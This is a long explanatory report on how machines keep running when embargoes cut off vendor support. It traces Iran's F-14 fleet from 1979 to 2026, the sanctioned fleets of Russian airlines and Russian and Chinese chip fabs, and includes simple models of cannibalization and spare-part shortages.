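# Keeping advanced equipment running under embargo: Iran's F-14s, Russian airliners and sanctioned chip plants

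## What complex machines need from their makers, and what an embargo removes

Airliners, fighter jets and chipmaking machines depend on their makers long after the sale for parts, repairs, software, manuals, calibration and visiting engineers, together called vendor support. An embargo is a government ban on selling a country goods, parts or services. Makers also withdraw support when sanctions or export controls make it illegal or risky to continue. The word embargo covers both cases here because they leave the owner in the same position. The owner keeps the machine, usually in working order, along with its stocks of parts and its mechanics' knowledge.

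Supporting machines after they are sold is a large business. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, had total sales of 32.7 billion euros, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Heise online's *Lithography systems* puts revenue from maintaining and upgrading machines already in use at 8.2 billion euros, about a quarter of that total.

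Experts can misjudge how soon the loss of support will affect an industry. When Western countries cut off Russian aviation in 2022, some experts predicted that the country's commercial airlines would last two weeks. Nine months later, domestic flights were running more or less as usual, as DW's *Sanctions* (2022) reported. The aerospace consultant Richard Aboulafia then told DW that scrounging parts and stripping jets would work for six to twelve months. That estimate was also too short. In June 2026, about four-fifths of the aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were still in service, according to a newspaper count reported in The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). The timing is hard to predict partly because support takes several forms, and an owner misses some within days and others only after a decade.

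### What stops flowing, and how soon it matters

An embargo removes certification first, within days, but an owner can choose to keep operating the equipment anyway. An airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it, and many of the Western jets in Russian service were on Bermuda's register. On 12 March 2022 the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority (BCAA) suspended the certificates of all of them. Under BCAA's *International Sanctions Press Statement* (2022), any jet in the air at 23:59 UTC lost its certificate on landing. BCAA's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022), issued ten days later, attributed the decision to the absence of current airworthiness data and the suspension of maintenance approvals. The jets themselves were unchanged, and Russia put them on its own register and kept flying them. Their owners may have trouble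 later, because jets without a full record of their parts are effectively impossible to resell, as *Russian airlines are flying high despite sanctions* (Philip, 2023) pointed out. A less visible loss is that nobody outside the airline now confirms that a repair is sound.

Consumables are the chemicals, gases, filters, oils and tyres that a machine uses up in normal operation. Losing them causes problems within days or weeks. Chip plants are especially vulnerable. When Washington withdrew a waiver that had let the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC ship supplies freely to its plant in China, Fortune (2025) noted that such plants need regular imports, from spare parts to chemicals. Aircraft can go longer without new supplies. Philip puts the first service beyond daily inspections at roughly 200 flights, or about seven weeks for a jet making four flights a day.

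Spare parts usually take months to arrive. A washing machine is useless once its pump fails, however good the drum, and a fleet is likewise limited by its scarcest part. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for the US Congress, shows that parts run short even for America's newest fighter, which has its makers' full support. The main contractor found enough supply capacity for 95 percent of the aircraft's parts and a shortfall for only 2 percent, or 48 parts. Some of those 48, such as the canopy, were among the top reasons jets were unfit to fly missions.

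Some aircraft parts must be replaced when they reach a set limit, even if they still work. US aviation rules, in eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts*, define a life-limited part as any part with a mandatory replacement limit in the aircraft's design or maintenance instructions. The limit may be in hours, cycles (for an aircraft, roughly one take-off and landing) or another unit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Engine life-limited parts* (2022) covers engine parts such as disks, hubs and shafts, whose failure is likely to endanger the aircraft. For example, a disk with a limit of 20,000 cycles would last a little under fourteen years on a jet that flies four times a day.

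Drivers similarly change a car's timing belt at a set mileage because it gives little warning before it snaps. An owner under embargo can run a part past its limit, and it may last for years, but nobody without the maker's test data can estimate the risk well. Buying a used replacement is also difficult, because the buyer can't tell whether a disk without its history is still good. The US rules require whoever removes a life-limited part to use some method to deter its use past the limit, typically a record of its serial number and the life already used, and that record must go with the part when it is sold.

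When an embargo cuts off software support, the copy already in the machine keeps working. The owner may not notice the loss for weeks or months, until there is a fault it cannot decode or a correction it cannot install. Drivers face a similar problem when only the dealer's equipment can explain a dashboard warning light. Aboulafia thought Iran a poor guide to Russia's prospects because Iranian airlines fly mostly models from the 1970s and 1980s, while Russia's jets depend far more on regular updates and modern chips. Software can be a problem even without an embargo. US Air Force officials told GAO that the service had accepted new F-35s that could not fly missions because their software was late.

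Owners get the maker's knowledge through manuals and visiting engineers, and under an embargo they lose it gradually. An owner with a full set of manuals can do routine work for a year or more before finding damage that the manuals leave to the maker. GAO found that American mechanics, who face no embargo, could not repair significant corrosion on the F-35 without the contractor's help because they lacked the technical data. When engineers stop visiting, equipment can keep running for months while its performance slowly declines, and the people who use it every day may be the last to notice.

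Makers lose knowledge as well. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography machine in the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still in use. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, keeping them running until at least 2035 has meant dealing with obsolete electronics, suppliers that no longer support their parts, and the retirement of experienced engineers. The company's remedies include recovering lost documentation and reverse engineering, which means measuring and analysing an existing part to work out how to make it. If the firm that designed the machine has to do this, an embargoed owner should expect to do much more of it. Thirty-year-old machines can still be productive, at least with their maker's support. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the last 30 years remain in use.

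The loss of heavy overhaul takes the longest to show. Heavy overhaul, which air forces call depot-level maintenance, is repair that needs a specialised workshop, test equipment and full disassembly. In American law, govinfo's *Definition of depot-level maintenance and repair* covers the overhaul, upgrading or rebuilding of parts and assemblies, along with some software maintenance. A lift in a block of flats can run for many years on grease and adjustment before somebody has to take out the motor. Airliners, according to Philip, are taken apart for a thorough examination every decade or so. In a fleet of 100 jets of evenly spread ages, about ten are due each year. If the owner has lost its overhaul shop, aircraft therefore go out of service gradually, and the effect may seem small in the first year or two.

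### Running, and running to specification

Availability is the share of machines that are fit for use, or the share of time that a single machine is. If 80 jets out of 100 can fly today, the fleet's availability is 80 percent. If one machine is down for three days in thirty, its availability is 90 percent. Both figures depend on how "fit for use" is defined.

The US military tracks the share of time an F-35 can fly and perform at least one of its missions, and the share of time it can perform all of them. GAO reports that these were 44 and 25 percent in fiscal year 2025, down from 67 and 38 percent four years earlier. So for more than two-fifths of the time that an F-35 was fit to fly a mission, it could not perform all of them. A fighter that can take off but has a dead radar may count as available on the looser measure, and a flypast of a government's old jets likewise doesn't show that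 they can do more than fly.

These numbers also come from a fleet with full vendor support and the Pentagon's budget. A low figure from Iran or Russia therefore needs a baseline before anyone blames an embargo for it. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that nearly a fifth of the largest Russian airlines' planes were grounded and, more informatively, that this is double the normal rate.

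Chipmakers formally separate a machine's reliability and availability from its productivity. The industry association SEMI covers the first two in its E10 standard, which includes a measure of supplier-dependent uptime, and productivity in another standard, E79. People can still disagree about whether a machine is available. *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, by INFICON, a company that sells to chip plants, gives the example of a machine that engineers are using for experiments. The equipment engineer counts it as up, but the production supervisor who wants it for paying work has reason to disagree.

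Productivity measures add speed and quality. In its simplest form the sum is a multiplication:

useful output = availability × speed × yield

Speed here is a fraction of the rated speed, and yield is the share of chips that work. A machine that is available 90 percent of the time, runs at 80 percent of its rated speed and has a 70 percent yield produces 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about half, of the working chips it could, even though it is nearly always on.

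### Fabs, scanners and process nodes

A fab is a plant that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. For each layer of a chip, machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on the film, etch away the material the pattern leaves exposed, and strip off the remaining film. According to ASML, going from bare wafer to finished chip involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months. Because the steps run in sequence, a fault in one can spoil months of work in the others.

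The scanner is the lithography machine that prints patterns onto the wafer. It shines light through a master pattern or reflects it off one, shrinks the image onto a small area of the wafer, then moves the wafer and prints again. DUV scanners use deep ultraviolet light and print most layers of most chips. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, to print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes them. Layers have to line up so exactly that a slight error can ruin the whole chip, so a scanner that has drifted out of alignment can keep running at full speed while producing scrap. ASML, which sells the control software for its scanners, says they could not print the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without it.

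A process node is the label for a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 90 nm or 5 nm. The number once matched a dimension on the chip but no longer does. Smaller numbers refer to newer generations, which are harder to manufacture.

### Four embargoes

Iran bought F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s and lost American support after the 1979 revolution. It has since had more than four decades to try different ways of keeping them flying. The aircraft were designed before such machines relied heavily on software.

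Russian airlines lost the support of Boeing, Airbus and their suppliers within weeks in 2022. Foreign leasing companies demanded more than 500 jets back, but Russia kept them. A year later, the airlines were still operating 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, down from 544, according to Philip. This case is the best documented because outsiders can track airliners.

Chip plants in Russia and Belarus also lost Western suppliers after the invasion. They make old generations of chips, and used equipment for making these is available around the world.

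Chinese fabs face only partial limits and can still buy many foreign machines and much of the service. A draft American law, the MATCH Act, would end repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

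This report compares a 1970s fighter with airliners and chip plants because no single case can answer the question about advanced chipmaking tools. Iran has the longest record, Russian aviation has the most visible one, and the chip plants are closest to the machines in question. If such different machines fail in the same order, the loss of support itself probably explains the pattern, while age and precision are the first explanations to consider for any differences.

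Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in it. A sanctioned government wants to look unaffected. Its enemies want the embargo to look effective, or easy to evade if they are lobbying for a tighter one. Vendors and plant owners benefit when people believe that equipment can't run without them. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "not operable" because they depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the US for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis (eeNews Europe, *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC 'not operable', says chairman*). Each of these dependencies is plausible, but Liu also had a strong reason to discourage an invasion.

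Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, cited company data showing that Russian airlines flew its jets more in the second half of 2022 than before the pandemic, even though this could make Airbus's support look less necessary. Similarly, the count of grounded Russian airliners in 2026 came from Kommersant, a Moscow newspaper.

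## Iran's F-14 fleet from 1979 to 2026

Iran had received 79 F-14s when American support ended in 1979. The Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had ordered 80 in 1974, mainly to stop Soviet MiG-25 spy planes from flying over the country, but the last one never reached Iran. The F-14 was a two-seat interceptor, and most of its value lay in its powerful radar and the Phoenix, a missile that could hit another aircraft from about 100 miles away. A radar officer in the back seat operated both.

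The sale also included ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). According to ACIG, a military history website, the Iranians learned of Israel's problems in 1973 and began ordering enough parts and weapons to fight for many months without outside help. They managed these stocks with an automated inventory system called Peacelog. This in effect prepared Iran for an embargo, though it had not expected one from its own supplier. By late 1978 Iran also had 284 Phoenix missiles, ten of them training rounds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*.

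Trained people were scarcer. Smithsonian reports that 120 pilots and radar officers had been trained by 1979 and another 100 people were still in training. According to the CIA's *Iran* (1980), a memorandum using information up to 1 May 1980 (the agency's website misdates it to 1989), fewer than 100 pilots had trained on the F-14 before the revolution, and only three had finished the whole combat course. No radar officer had got past the first stage, which covered firing one missile at one target. Iran had owned its older American fighters, the F-4 and F-5, for more than ten years and had many more people who knew them.

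Iran then lost many of its F-14 pilots and technicians. Smithsonian reports that 27 F-14 pilots left the country in 1979, including all but two of the original group. A pilot it calls Javad stayed, and a close friend arrested him at gunpoint in front of his family. Javad recalled that many Iranian technicians left with the Americans, and that the new regime jailed some of those who remained and murdered several. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) estimates that the clerics purged more than a third of the air force's 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war with Iraq began.

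### The forecast of 1980

Analysts predicted in a 1980 memorandum that few if any of Iran's 76 F-14s would be airworthy after the end of that year if they kept deteriorating at the same rate. A severe shortage of parts and poor maintenance had already forced ground crews to cannibalize many of the jets, taking working parts from one aircraft to repair another. The analysts thought that few of the flyable jets were ready for combat, and that parking them would not preserve them because complicated equipment develops faults when nobody uses it.

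The same analysts admitted that they could not tell how many F-14s were working at the time, so they were projecting a decline from an unknown starting point. The rate they used also came from a year when the new government barely wanted the aircraft. According to Michigan Public, it had discussed selling the F-14s and their missiles back to the United States.

Others also underestimated Iran's air force. On 24 September 1980, two days after Iraq launched its full invasion, a newspaper published Pinder's *Iran forces crippled by embargo on spares*, a Reuters report from London. It said defence experts thought Iran's ability to defend itself against air attack had probably been crippled. Iraq's leaders seem to have believed the same. Bergquist's *The Role of Airpower in the Iran-Iraq War*, a 1988 study by a US Air Force officer, argues that they discounted Iran's threats of retaliation because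 they thought its air force was too weak to carry them out. But Iranian aircraft bombed Iraqi oil sites, and Iraq had to halt its oil exports on 26 September.

According to Smithsonian, about a dozen F-14s were flying border patrols within days of the first clashes in September 1980. Trench Art, a military news site, credits technicians who stripped parts from grounded jets. The CIA's 1984 assessment gives a higher figure of 30 working F-14s that month, calculated by applying an estimated readiness rate of 40 percent to the 76 aircraft.

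The fastest change was in personnel. Bergquist notes that Iran recalled former military personnel on 20 September, and the regime released Javad when the war began. Farzin Nadimi, an Iran specialist at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, told NPR that purged F-14 pilots came back and taught a new pilot course. According to Trench Art, Iran assembled 60 loyal pilots and 24 radar officers. That was enough for 24 full crews, so even if mechanics had repaired all 76 jets immediately, most would have stayed on the ground or flown without a radar officer. Years later, an F-14 pilot named Hashemi told Smithsonian that the air force had great pilots but very few good radar officers.

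Iran also had the Shah's stocks. Nadimi says they were large, although the air force used up the parts very quickly. The weapons lasted longer. According to ACIG, the air force was still using bombs and missiles from the 1970s in 1986, though many caused trouble because they were past their shelf life. The CIA found a severe shortage of parts as early as May 1980, which is odd given these supplies. Perhaps a purged and demoralised air force couldn't find or fit the parts it owned, or perhaps the warehouses held the wrong ones.

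### Rationed flying

The CIA had noticed in early 1980 that Iran was flying its F-4s and F-5s at perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the rate before the revolution, partly because it feared using up its American parts. At a fifth of the planned flying, a ten-year stock would last less than fifty years, because seals and batteries age on the shelf and idle aircraft develop faults of their own. The saving stopped when the war came. Air combat was heaviest in the first two months, and the losses then forced Iran to fly less again.

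Iran had a strategic reason to hold its aircraft back. Iran and Iraq could each easily bomb the other's oil industry, and neither could defend its own completely. Bergquist argues that each air force was therefore most useful as a threat, since it could retaliate only while it still had aircraft. Neither government could count on a supplier to replace losses, so losing an aircraft might not have been worthwhile for Iran even if it had shot down two Iraqi ones.

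The air force used the F-14s as interceptors, kept them away from Iraqi surface-to-air missiles, and assigned them to guard a few important sites, chiefly Tehran and the oil terminal on Kharg Island. The 1984 CIA assessment describes patrols of four to six hours with two or three refuellings in the air. In *Persian ‘Cats* (2007), Tom Cooper and Farzad Bishop, historians of the Iranian air force, report that some patrols lasted ten hours. Their book draws largely on the Iranian side of the war. Long patrols provided more cover for each take-off and landing, although engines and radars still wore with every hour of use.

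### Counting aircraft from above

For *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft*, published in March 1984, CIA analysts searched overhead images of Iranian bases and repair plants for aircraft "capable of flight", a better method than projecting a trend. They treated signs of activity around a jet as evidence that it worked. Groups of aircraft parked at random off the runway were junk, probably dumped there after mechanics had removed their scarce parts and electronics. Other derelicts stood near runways, and the analysts suspected that Iran had put them there to look like working aircraft. They knew that more fighters were inside shelters and repair halls, but assumed that these did not work because they saw none of the usual activity around them.

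At the end of 1983, Iran had an estimated 14 to 20 working F-14s, along with 30 to 36 F-4s and 17 to 21 F-5s, which were older types. Before the war with Iraq, it had owned about 450 fighters.

The number of working military aircraft had risen slightly in the second half of 1983, which surprised the analysts because combat losses and maintenance trouble should have reduced it. They had no information that Iran had obtained parts abroad, though they thought secret purchases were possible. They guessed that Iran might have become better at cannibalizing derelict aircraft, or might have started flying aircraft with some systems broken, which several informants had already reported.

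The difference matters for judging an embargo, but overhead images cannot show it. If mechanics had learned to strip derelicts more efficiently, Iran had more usable fighters. If commanders had instead lowered the standard for flying, Iran had more aircraft in the air but possibly no more fighting power than before.

The study also contains an early sign of trouble with heavy overhaul. A source whom the CIA considered reliable said that an F-4's periodic overhaul now took four to six months, up from two or three before the war. If twelve F-4s came due each year, the slower overhauls would raise the number in the workshop at any moment from two or three to between four and six, even if none of the aircraft had a new fault.

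### Why the counts disagree

The wartime figures for the F-14 run from about a dozen to 40, and two of the furthest apart are for the same year.

| Date | F-14s | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | about 12 | On patrol soon after the first clashes | Smithsonian magazine |
| September 1980 | 30 | Working, from an estimated 40 percent readiness rate | CIA, September 1984 |
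| End of 1983 | 14 to 20 | Capable of flight, judged from images | CIA, March 1984 |
| Mid-1984 | 10 to 15 | Working, out of 70 held | CIA, September 1984 |
| 1984 | 40 | Working | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Working | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1980 to 1988 | 20 to 30 | Working, according to Nadimi | Michigan Public |
| 1988 | 34 | Airworthy, out of 68 surviving | Trench Art |

Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a working aircraft. The CIA's September 1984 assessment put Iran's fighters of all types at 65 to 80, but said the number might be as high as 120 if it included aircraft without the equipment or weapons for combat. Smithsonian's series begins with 60 F-14s, but that was the number Iran initially aimed to keep working. The magazine also reports that about 40 percent of the fleet was combat-ready at any one time. If that share applies to the 40 jets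 of 1984, 16 were combat-ready, which is close to both CIA counts. This may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if the Iranians counted the jets they maintained and the Americans counted those they saw in use.

The imagery count would have missed a jet that sat fully repaired in a shelter for months, as a rationed interceptor might, and would have included a convincing derelict near a runway. The pilots who spoke to Smithsonian, mostly under false names, were remembering events from decades earlier and were proud of what they had done. For 1984, the CIA's range of 10 to 20 is the better estimate of jets in regular use, and Trench Art cites a figure of about 15 from Farhad Nassirkhani, an Iranian air force major. The higher numbers may be fair estimates of how many Iran could have flown in an emergency.

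Sources also disagree about the cause of the decline. Smithsonian blames intensive flying and too few qualified mechanics, and rejects the common view that parts were the problem. Some of the CIA's evidence supports this. In 1984 about 120 foreign technicians, many of them Filipino and Korean, were doing or supervising the air force's difficult maintenance. Iranian ground crews had also sabotaged aircraft, forcing several F-14s into emergency landings. The CIA's analysts attributed much of the sabotage to the crews' long-standing resentment of the pilots' privileges.

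But the transport fleet suggests that a shortage of parts mattered more than a shortage of mechanics by the end of 1983. The same air force, after the same purges, still had twelve Boeing 747s and eight 707s in working order then. Airlines all over the world flew those models, so their parts were much easier to buy, whereas F-14 parts came only from the United States and were almost impossible to get. A shortage of mechanics can't easily explain why the transports did so much better, even if they were simpler to maintain. Most likely, the lack of people was the bigger constraint in 1980, when recalling them helped put jets back in the air within days, and the lack of parts became the bigger constraint as stocks ran down.

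### What the wartime fleet could do

Nobody has a reliable count of the F-14s' victories in the war with Iraq. Iran claimed at least 160 victories, 55 of them confirmed, and 16 F-14s lost, seven in accidents, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*. Trench Art's figures are about 200 claimed and 64 confirmed. Smithsonian considers an accurate count impossible because people tampered with the air force's records during and after the war for political, religious and personal reasons. Sources also disagree about the jets' role. In December 1981 The New York Times reported that they had not fought, but had stood back and used their radars to direct other aircraft. Cooper and Bishop credit them with more than 50 victories in the first six months. The CIA later listed airborne control among the F-14s' missions, so the newspaper was probably right that they directed other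 aircraft but wrong that they did not fight.

The Iranian pilots say that their greatest effect was making Iraqis turn back. Cooper and Bishop write that the mere presence of an F-14 made hundreds of Iraqi formations abandon their attacks. But in 1984 the CIA's analysts wrote that Iran's defensive patrols had failed to prevent periodic Iraqi air strikes on cities and economic targets, and that Iraq had hit merchant ships at will for two years.

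Both accounts can be right because there were so few aircraft. If fifteen F-14s each flew one patrol of four to six hours every day, two to four would be in the air on average. This estimate is optimistic, since no fleet under embargo flies every jet every day. Two to four jets are enough to guard an oil terminal and perhaps the capital, but Iran is more than twice the size of France.

Deterrence also worked only on pilots who believed that the F-14s were there. A former Iranian pilot told Smithsonian about questioning an Iraqi officer whom F-14s had shot down in February 1986. The prisoner was certain that Iran had no working F-14s left.

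The missiles and radars failed before the airframes did. By 1984 few of the Phoenix missiles worked, and in 1986 the air force suspended their use because it lacked batteries for them. At the end of the war in 1988, according to Trench Art, 34 of the 68 surviving F-14s were airworthy and two had working radars. Availability was therefore 50 percent counting all airworthy jets, compared with the 44 percent that American auditors found for the fully supported F-35, but only 3 percent counting jets with a working radar. The radar figure has a single source and may be too low, since Cooper and Bishop credit one F-14 with shooting down three Iraqi Mirages in a single day that February. It is consistent, however, with the fleet's losses in July 1988, when Iraqi Mirages with new French missiles shot down two F-14s in one engagement.

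### From the ceasefire to the last strikes

The fleet's later history is harder to establish, because the satellite studies that the CIA has declassified stop in the 1980s and Iran had good reason to exaggerate. The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026) explains how Iran's air force graded its jets. A fully mission-capable F-14 had working fire control, weapons and navigation systems, and stood alert or flew combat missions. A partly mission-capable one was usually good enough for training, and mechanics could bring it up to standard if war came. Earlier reports estimated that about 70 percent of the airworthy jets were fully capable. At an Iranian air show in 2018, observers estimated that about two dozen were ready for combat and 16 more partly ready. A 2019 survey found 24 in service at Isfahan, the fleet's main base.

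Other sources rate the fleet much lower. The Space Review accepts that Iran may at times have had two or three dozen flyable jets, but considers few of them fully capable. Even the number of airframes is uncertain. The Aviationist puts it at no more than 30 in recent years, compared with 40 in its figures for 2018, while Trench Art counted roughly four dozen survivors in June 2025, of which only a dozen were usually active. Cooper estimated that about ten aircraft, or one in eight of those delivered, were working in early 2026.

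The embargo caused only part of this decline. The US Navy, which had the maker's support and far more money, retired its last F-14s in 2006 because the type was old and needed so much maintenance. After that, no air force flew a supported fleet that could be compared with Iran's. Iran kept its F-14s flying because it had nothing better. It used cannibalized, home-made and smuggled parts, and faced corrosion and a shortage of money as well as the sanctions. The Washington Institute described an air force with below-average flying hours, a shrinking fleet it could not renew, and thirteen accidents in five years across all its aircraft. Rationing flights had once preserved the F-14s, but crews lose skill when they seldom fly.

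Israel began destroying what was left of the fleet in June 2025. TWZ's *Iranian F-14 ‘Persian Tomcats’ Obliterated In Israeli Airstrike* describes a video, released by Israel's military, of a strike on two F-14s parked outside shelters at Tehran's Mehrabad airport. A few days later the military released video of strikes on three more. The two at Mehrabad were derelicts that had been visible in satellite images for years, though they may have had some value as a source of parts.

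The strikes on Isfahan in March 2026 were more serious, and the number of F-14s they destroyed is in dispute. On 8 March the Israeli military said it had hit compounds where F-14s were stored. TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026) compares commercial satellite images from 22 February and 9 March. The earlier image shows five F-14s. The later one shows two of them wrecked, a large scorch mark where a third had stood, and the other two missing. At least ten other destroyed aircraft appear to be F-7s, a Chinese-made fighter. The Space Review, using images from the same company and the same day, counts at least eight destroyed F-14s.

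Cooper doubts that all of these were aircraft. He says that some of what Israel has shown is "absolutely 100% wooden decoys", and that anyone who knows where to look can see them standing in the same place for two to five years. Staying in one spot that long is good evidence that something doesn't fly, but weaker evidence that it is made of wood. A stripped F-14 doesn't move either, and in 1983 the CIA suspected Iran of using real derelicts as decoys. The distinction hardly matters for counting the working fleet. The jets that moved between images are more likely to be working aircraft, but nobody knows what happened to the two at Isfahan that had left their places.

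A US Senate bill suggests that Iran's F-14 fleet is gone. In April 2026 a committee approved the bill, which would allow one retired US Navy F-14 to fly again, after years in which the Pentagon had shredded F-14s to keep their parts from Iran. Jennings (2026), in *US ‘Maverick Act’ hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, takes this as a sign that no Iranian F-14s remained. The approval at least suggests that the senators had stopped worrying about them, but it is equally consistent with a few jets surviving in an underground shelter.

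By then the F-14 had little military value. In one of its last publicised missions, in December 2023, a single F-14 joined four Russian fighters escorting Vladimir Putin's airliner over Iran. Ward Carroll, a retired US Navy radar officer who flew in F-14s, told NPR that one "would have no chance" against an F-18 or F-35. TWZ found no major response from the Iranian air force in the first days of the 2026 war. The Iranian jets it lists as shot down were two Su-24 bombers and a Yak-130 trainer, all Russian designs.

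## Cannibalization: stripping some machines to run others

By the spring of 1980, Iranian ground crews were stripping some F-14s to repair others. Mechanics also do this in fleets that are not under embargo. GAO's *Military Aircraft* (2001) reported about 850,000 cannibalizations in the US Air Force and Navy from fiscal 1996 to 2000. The true number was higher, because as many as half of the Navy's may have gone unreported and the Army kept no overall count. Reports that Russian or Iranian mechanics are stripping jets for parts are therefore weak evidence that a fleet is close to failing.

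### How a part moves

An ordinary repair takes two steps, removing the failed part and fitting a spare. Cannibalization is used when the store has no spare, and it takes four. The maintenance controller first picks a donor machine, preferably one already out of service for another reason. Mechanics then remove the good part from the donor, remove the failed part from the machine they want to run, and fit the good part there. The fourth step is fitting a replacement to the donor when one arrives, which may never happen under an embargo.

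To remove a part, mechanics may have to open panels, disconnect cables and take out other parts that are in the way, and they then have to check everything they disturbed. The donor and recipient machines must also be similar enough for the part to fit and work, which may depend on the software version as well as the model.

Cannibalization raises availability without adding parts to the fleet, by concentrating the missing or broken parts in fewer machines. If one bicycle has a bent wheel and another has a snapped chain, neither can be ridden, but between them they contain all the parts of one working bicycle.

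### The arithmetic of shortages

Suppose a fleet is short of B_k units of part type k, and each machine needs q_k of them. If nobody swaps parts, every missing unit may be on a different machine, so the number of idle machines can be as high as the sum of all the shortages:

idle without swapping = up to B_1 + B_2 + B_3 + …

With full swapping, mechanics push the shortages together onto as few machines as possible. Only the worst shortage then counts:

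idle with full swapping = the largest B_k / q_k, rounded up

Take a fleet of 40 twin-engined aircraft with four kinds of part missing. (An actuator is a device that moves something, such as a flap.)

| Part | Units short | Needed per aircraft | Aircraft idle with full swapping, if this were the only shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Engine | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Actuator | 4 | 1 | 4 |
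| Generator | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Without swapping parts, up to 25 aircraft are idle and availability may be as low as 38 percent. With full swapping, six are idle and availability is 85 percent. Twenty-five is the worst case, since some aircraft will usually lack more than one part. If the shortages fall at random, about 20 aircraft are idle on average, and swapping gets 14 of them flying.

Even in the worst case, the work is modest. Mechanics take ten engines, four actuators and five generators from the six aircraft without radars, and installing these 19 parts returns 19 other aircraft to service.

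Full swapping also changes which parts are worth buying. One new radar returns one aircraft to service, whereas ten new engines without a radar return none. After the first radar, returning another aircraft takes a second radar, two engines and a generator, because the shortages of all three parts now ground the same number of aircraft.

In 1987 the US Army tested how much cannibalization helps by making some helicopter units stop doing it. According to GAO, their readiness rates dropped by more than 25 percent and recovered when cannibalization resumed. The effect was smaller than in the example, perhaps because the units had a working supply system and so had fewer missing parts to concentrate in a few helicopters.

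Swapping parts can't help when every machine has the same fault. In August 1999 the Army grounded its whole fleet of Chinook helicopters after mechanics found a cracked gear in one transmission, and it was still waiting for 75 transmissions in March 2001. Small fleets also gain less from swapping. If a chip plant has two identical scanners and loses one irreplaceable lens, it has one working scanner left.

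### Predicting the shortages

A planner needs to know the shortages in advance, and RAND, a US research organisation, built a family of models to estimate them for the Air Force. The first, from the 1960s, was METRIC, the Multi-Echelon Technique for Recoverable Item Control. Recoverable items are parts that a workshop can repair, and echelons are the levels of the repair system, such as an air base and the central depot that supports it.

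A later version, Dyna-METRIC, allows for conditions that change over time, such as when a war starts and aircraft suddenly fly more. *Dyna-METRIC Version 4* (Isaacson, Boren and colleagues, 1988) describes the repair system as a network of pipelines through which parts flow. For each type of part, the model calculates the probability of each possible number in repair or on order. It then combines the results for all types to estimate how many aircraft will be available and how many flights they can make.

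Palm's theorem, a result from queueing theory, explains the radar shortage in the example. If parts fail at random at a steady average rate, and no repair has to wait for another, the average number in repair is the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time. Suppose 24 radars a year go to a workshop that takes three months to repair each one. On average six are in the workshop, and that is the shortage if the store has no spares. If an embargo closes that workshop and a worse one takes six months, the shortage becomes twelve. Six more aircraft are then idle, even with full swapping, although the radars fail no more often.

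Planners must also decide how much swapping to assume when they stock spare parts. According to Gaver, Isaacson and Abell's *Estimating Aircraft Recoverable Spares Requirements with Cannibalization of Designated Items* (1993), the US Air Force assumed none when it calculated its peacetime stocks of repairable parts, but for its wartime stocks it assumed that mechanics would concentrate shortages in as few aircraft as possible. The three researchers found it cost-effective to plan peacetime stocks by counting on swaps only for designated parts.

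If mechanics in the fleet of 40 swap only radars and generators, which are fairly easy to unplug, missing engines and actuators ground up to 14 aircraft. Those 14 can supply every missing radar and generator, so 14 aircraft sit idle, compared with six under full swapping and 25 under none. Owners under embargo have a strong reason to attempt the harder swaps too, since they may have no other way to make the repair.

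### How long a fleet can live off itself

Gathering shortages is a one-time gain. After that, the fleet shrinks whenever it destroys scarce parts faster than it obtains new ones. Suppose each running machine destroys w units of its scarcest part a year, beyond anything local workshops can repair, and g units a year arrive from outside, usually through middlemen. Once the store is empty, the number of running machines, N, changes each year by

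change in N = g − w × N

The decline stops when the two terms are equal, at N = g/w. If w is 0.2, each aircraft ruins a radar every five years on average. If three radars arrive each year, the fleet settles near 3/0.2, or 15 aircraft. If none arrive, the fleet halves about every 3.5 years. The table starts from the 34 aircraft that full swapping kept in service.

| Years since the store ran out | Running, no radars arriving | Running, three radars a year arriving |
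|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 |
| 3.5 | 17 | 24 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 |
| 14 | 2 | 16 |

The final number does not depend on how many aircraft the owner had at the start. A fleet of 400 with the same three radars a year would also end up near 15, only later. Extra donors delay the decline, but if nothing arrives from outside, doubling the number of aircraft delays it by just 3.5 years.

A stock of spares hides the problem at first. The 34 aircraft use up about seven radars a year, so 20 radars in storage would last almost three years without imports. An observer counting flights in that period would see no decline and might conclude that the embargo had failed.

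As idle aircraft accumulate, they supply the rest of the fleet with every part except the one they all lack. An owner can therefore keep many aircraft flying by smuggling in a few types of part, until some other part becomes the scarcest. This is one reason to be cautious about estimates of an embargo's effect based on the total value of the parts it blocks.

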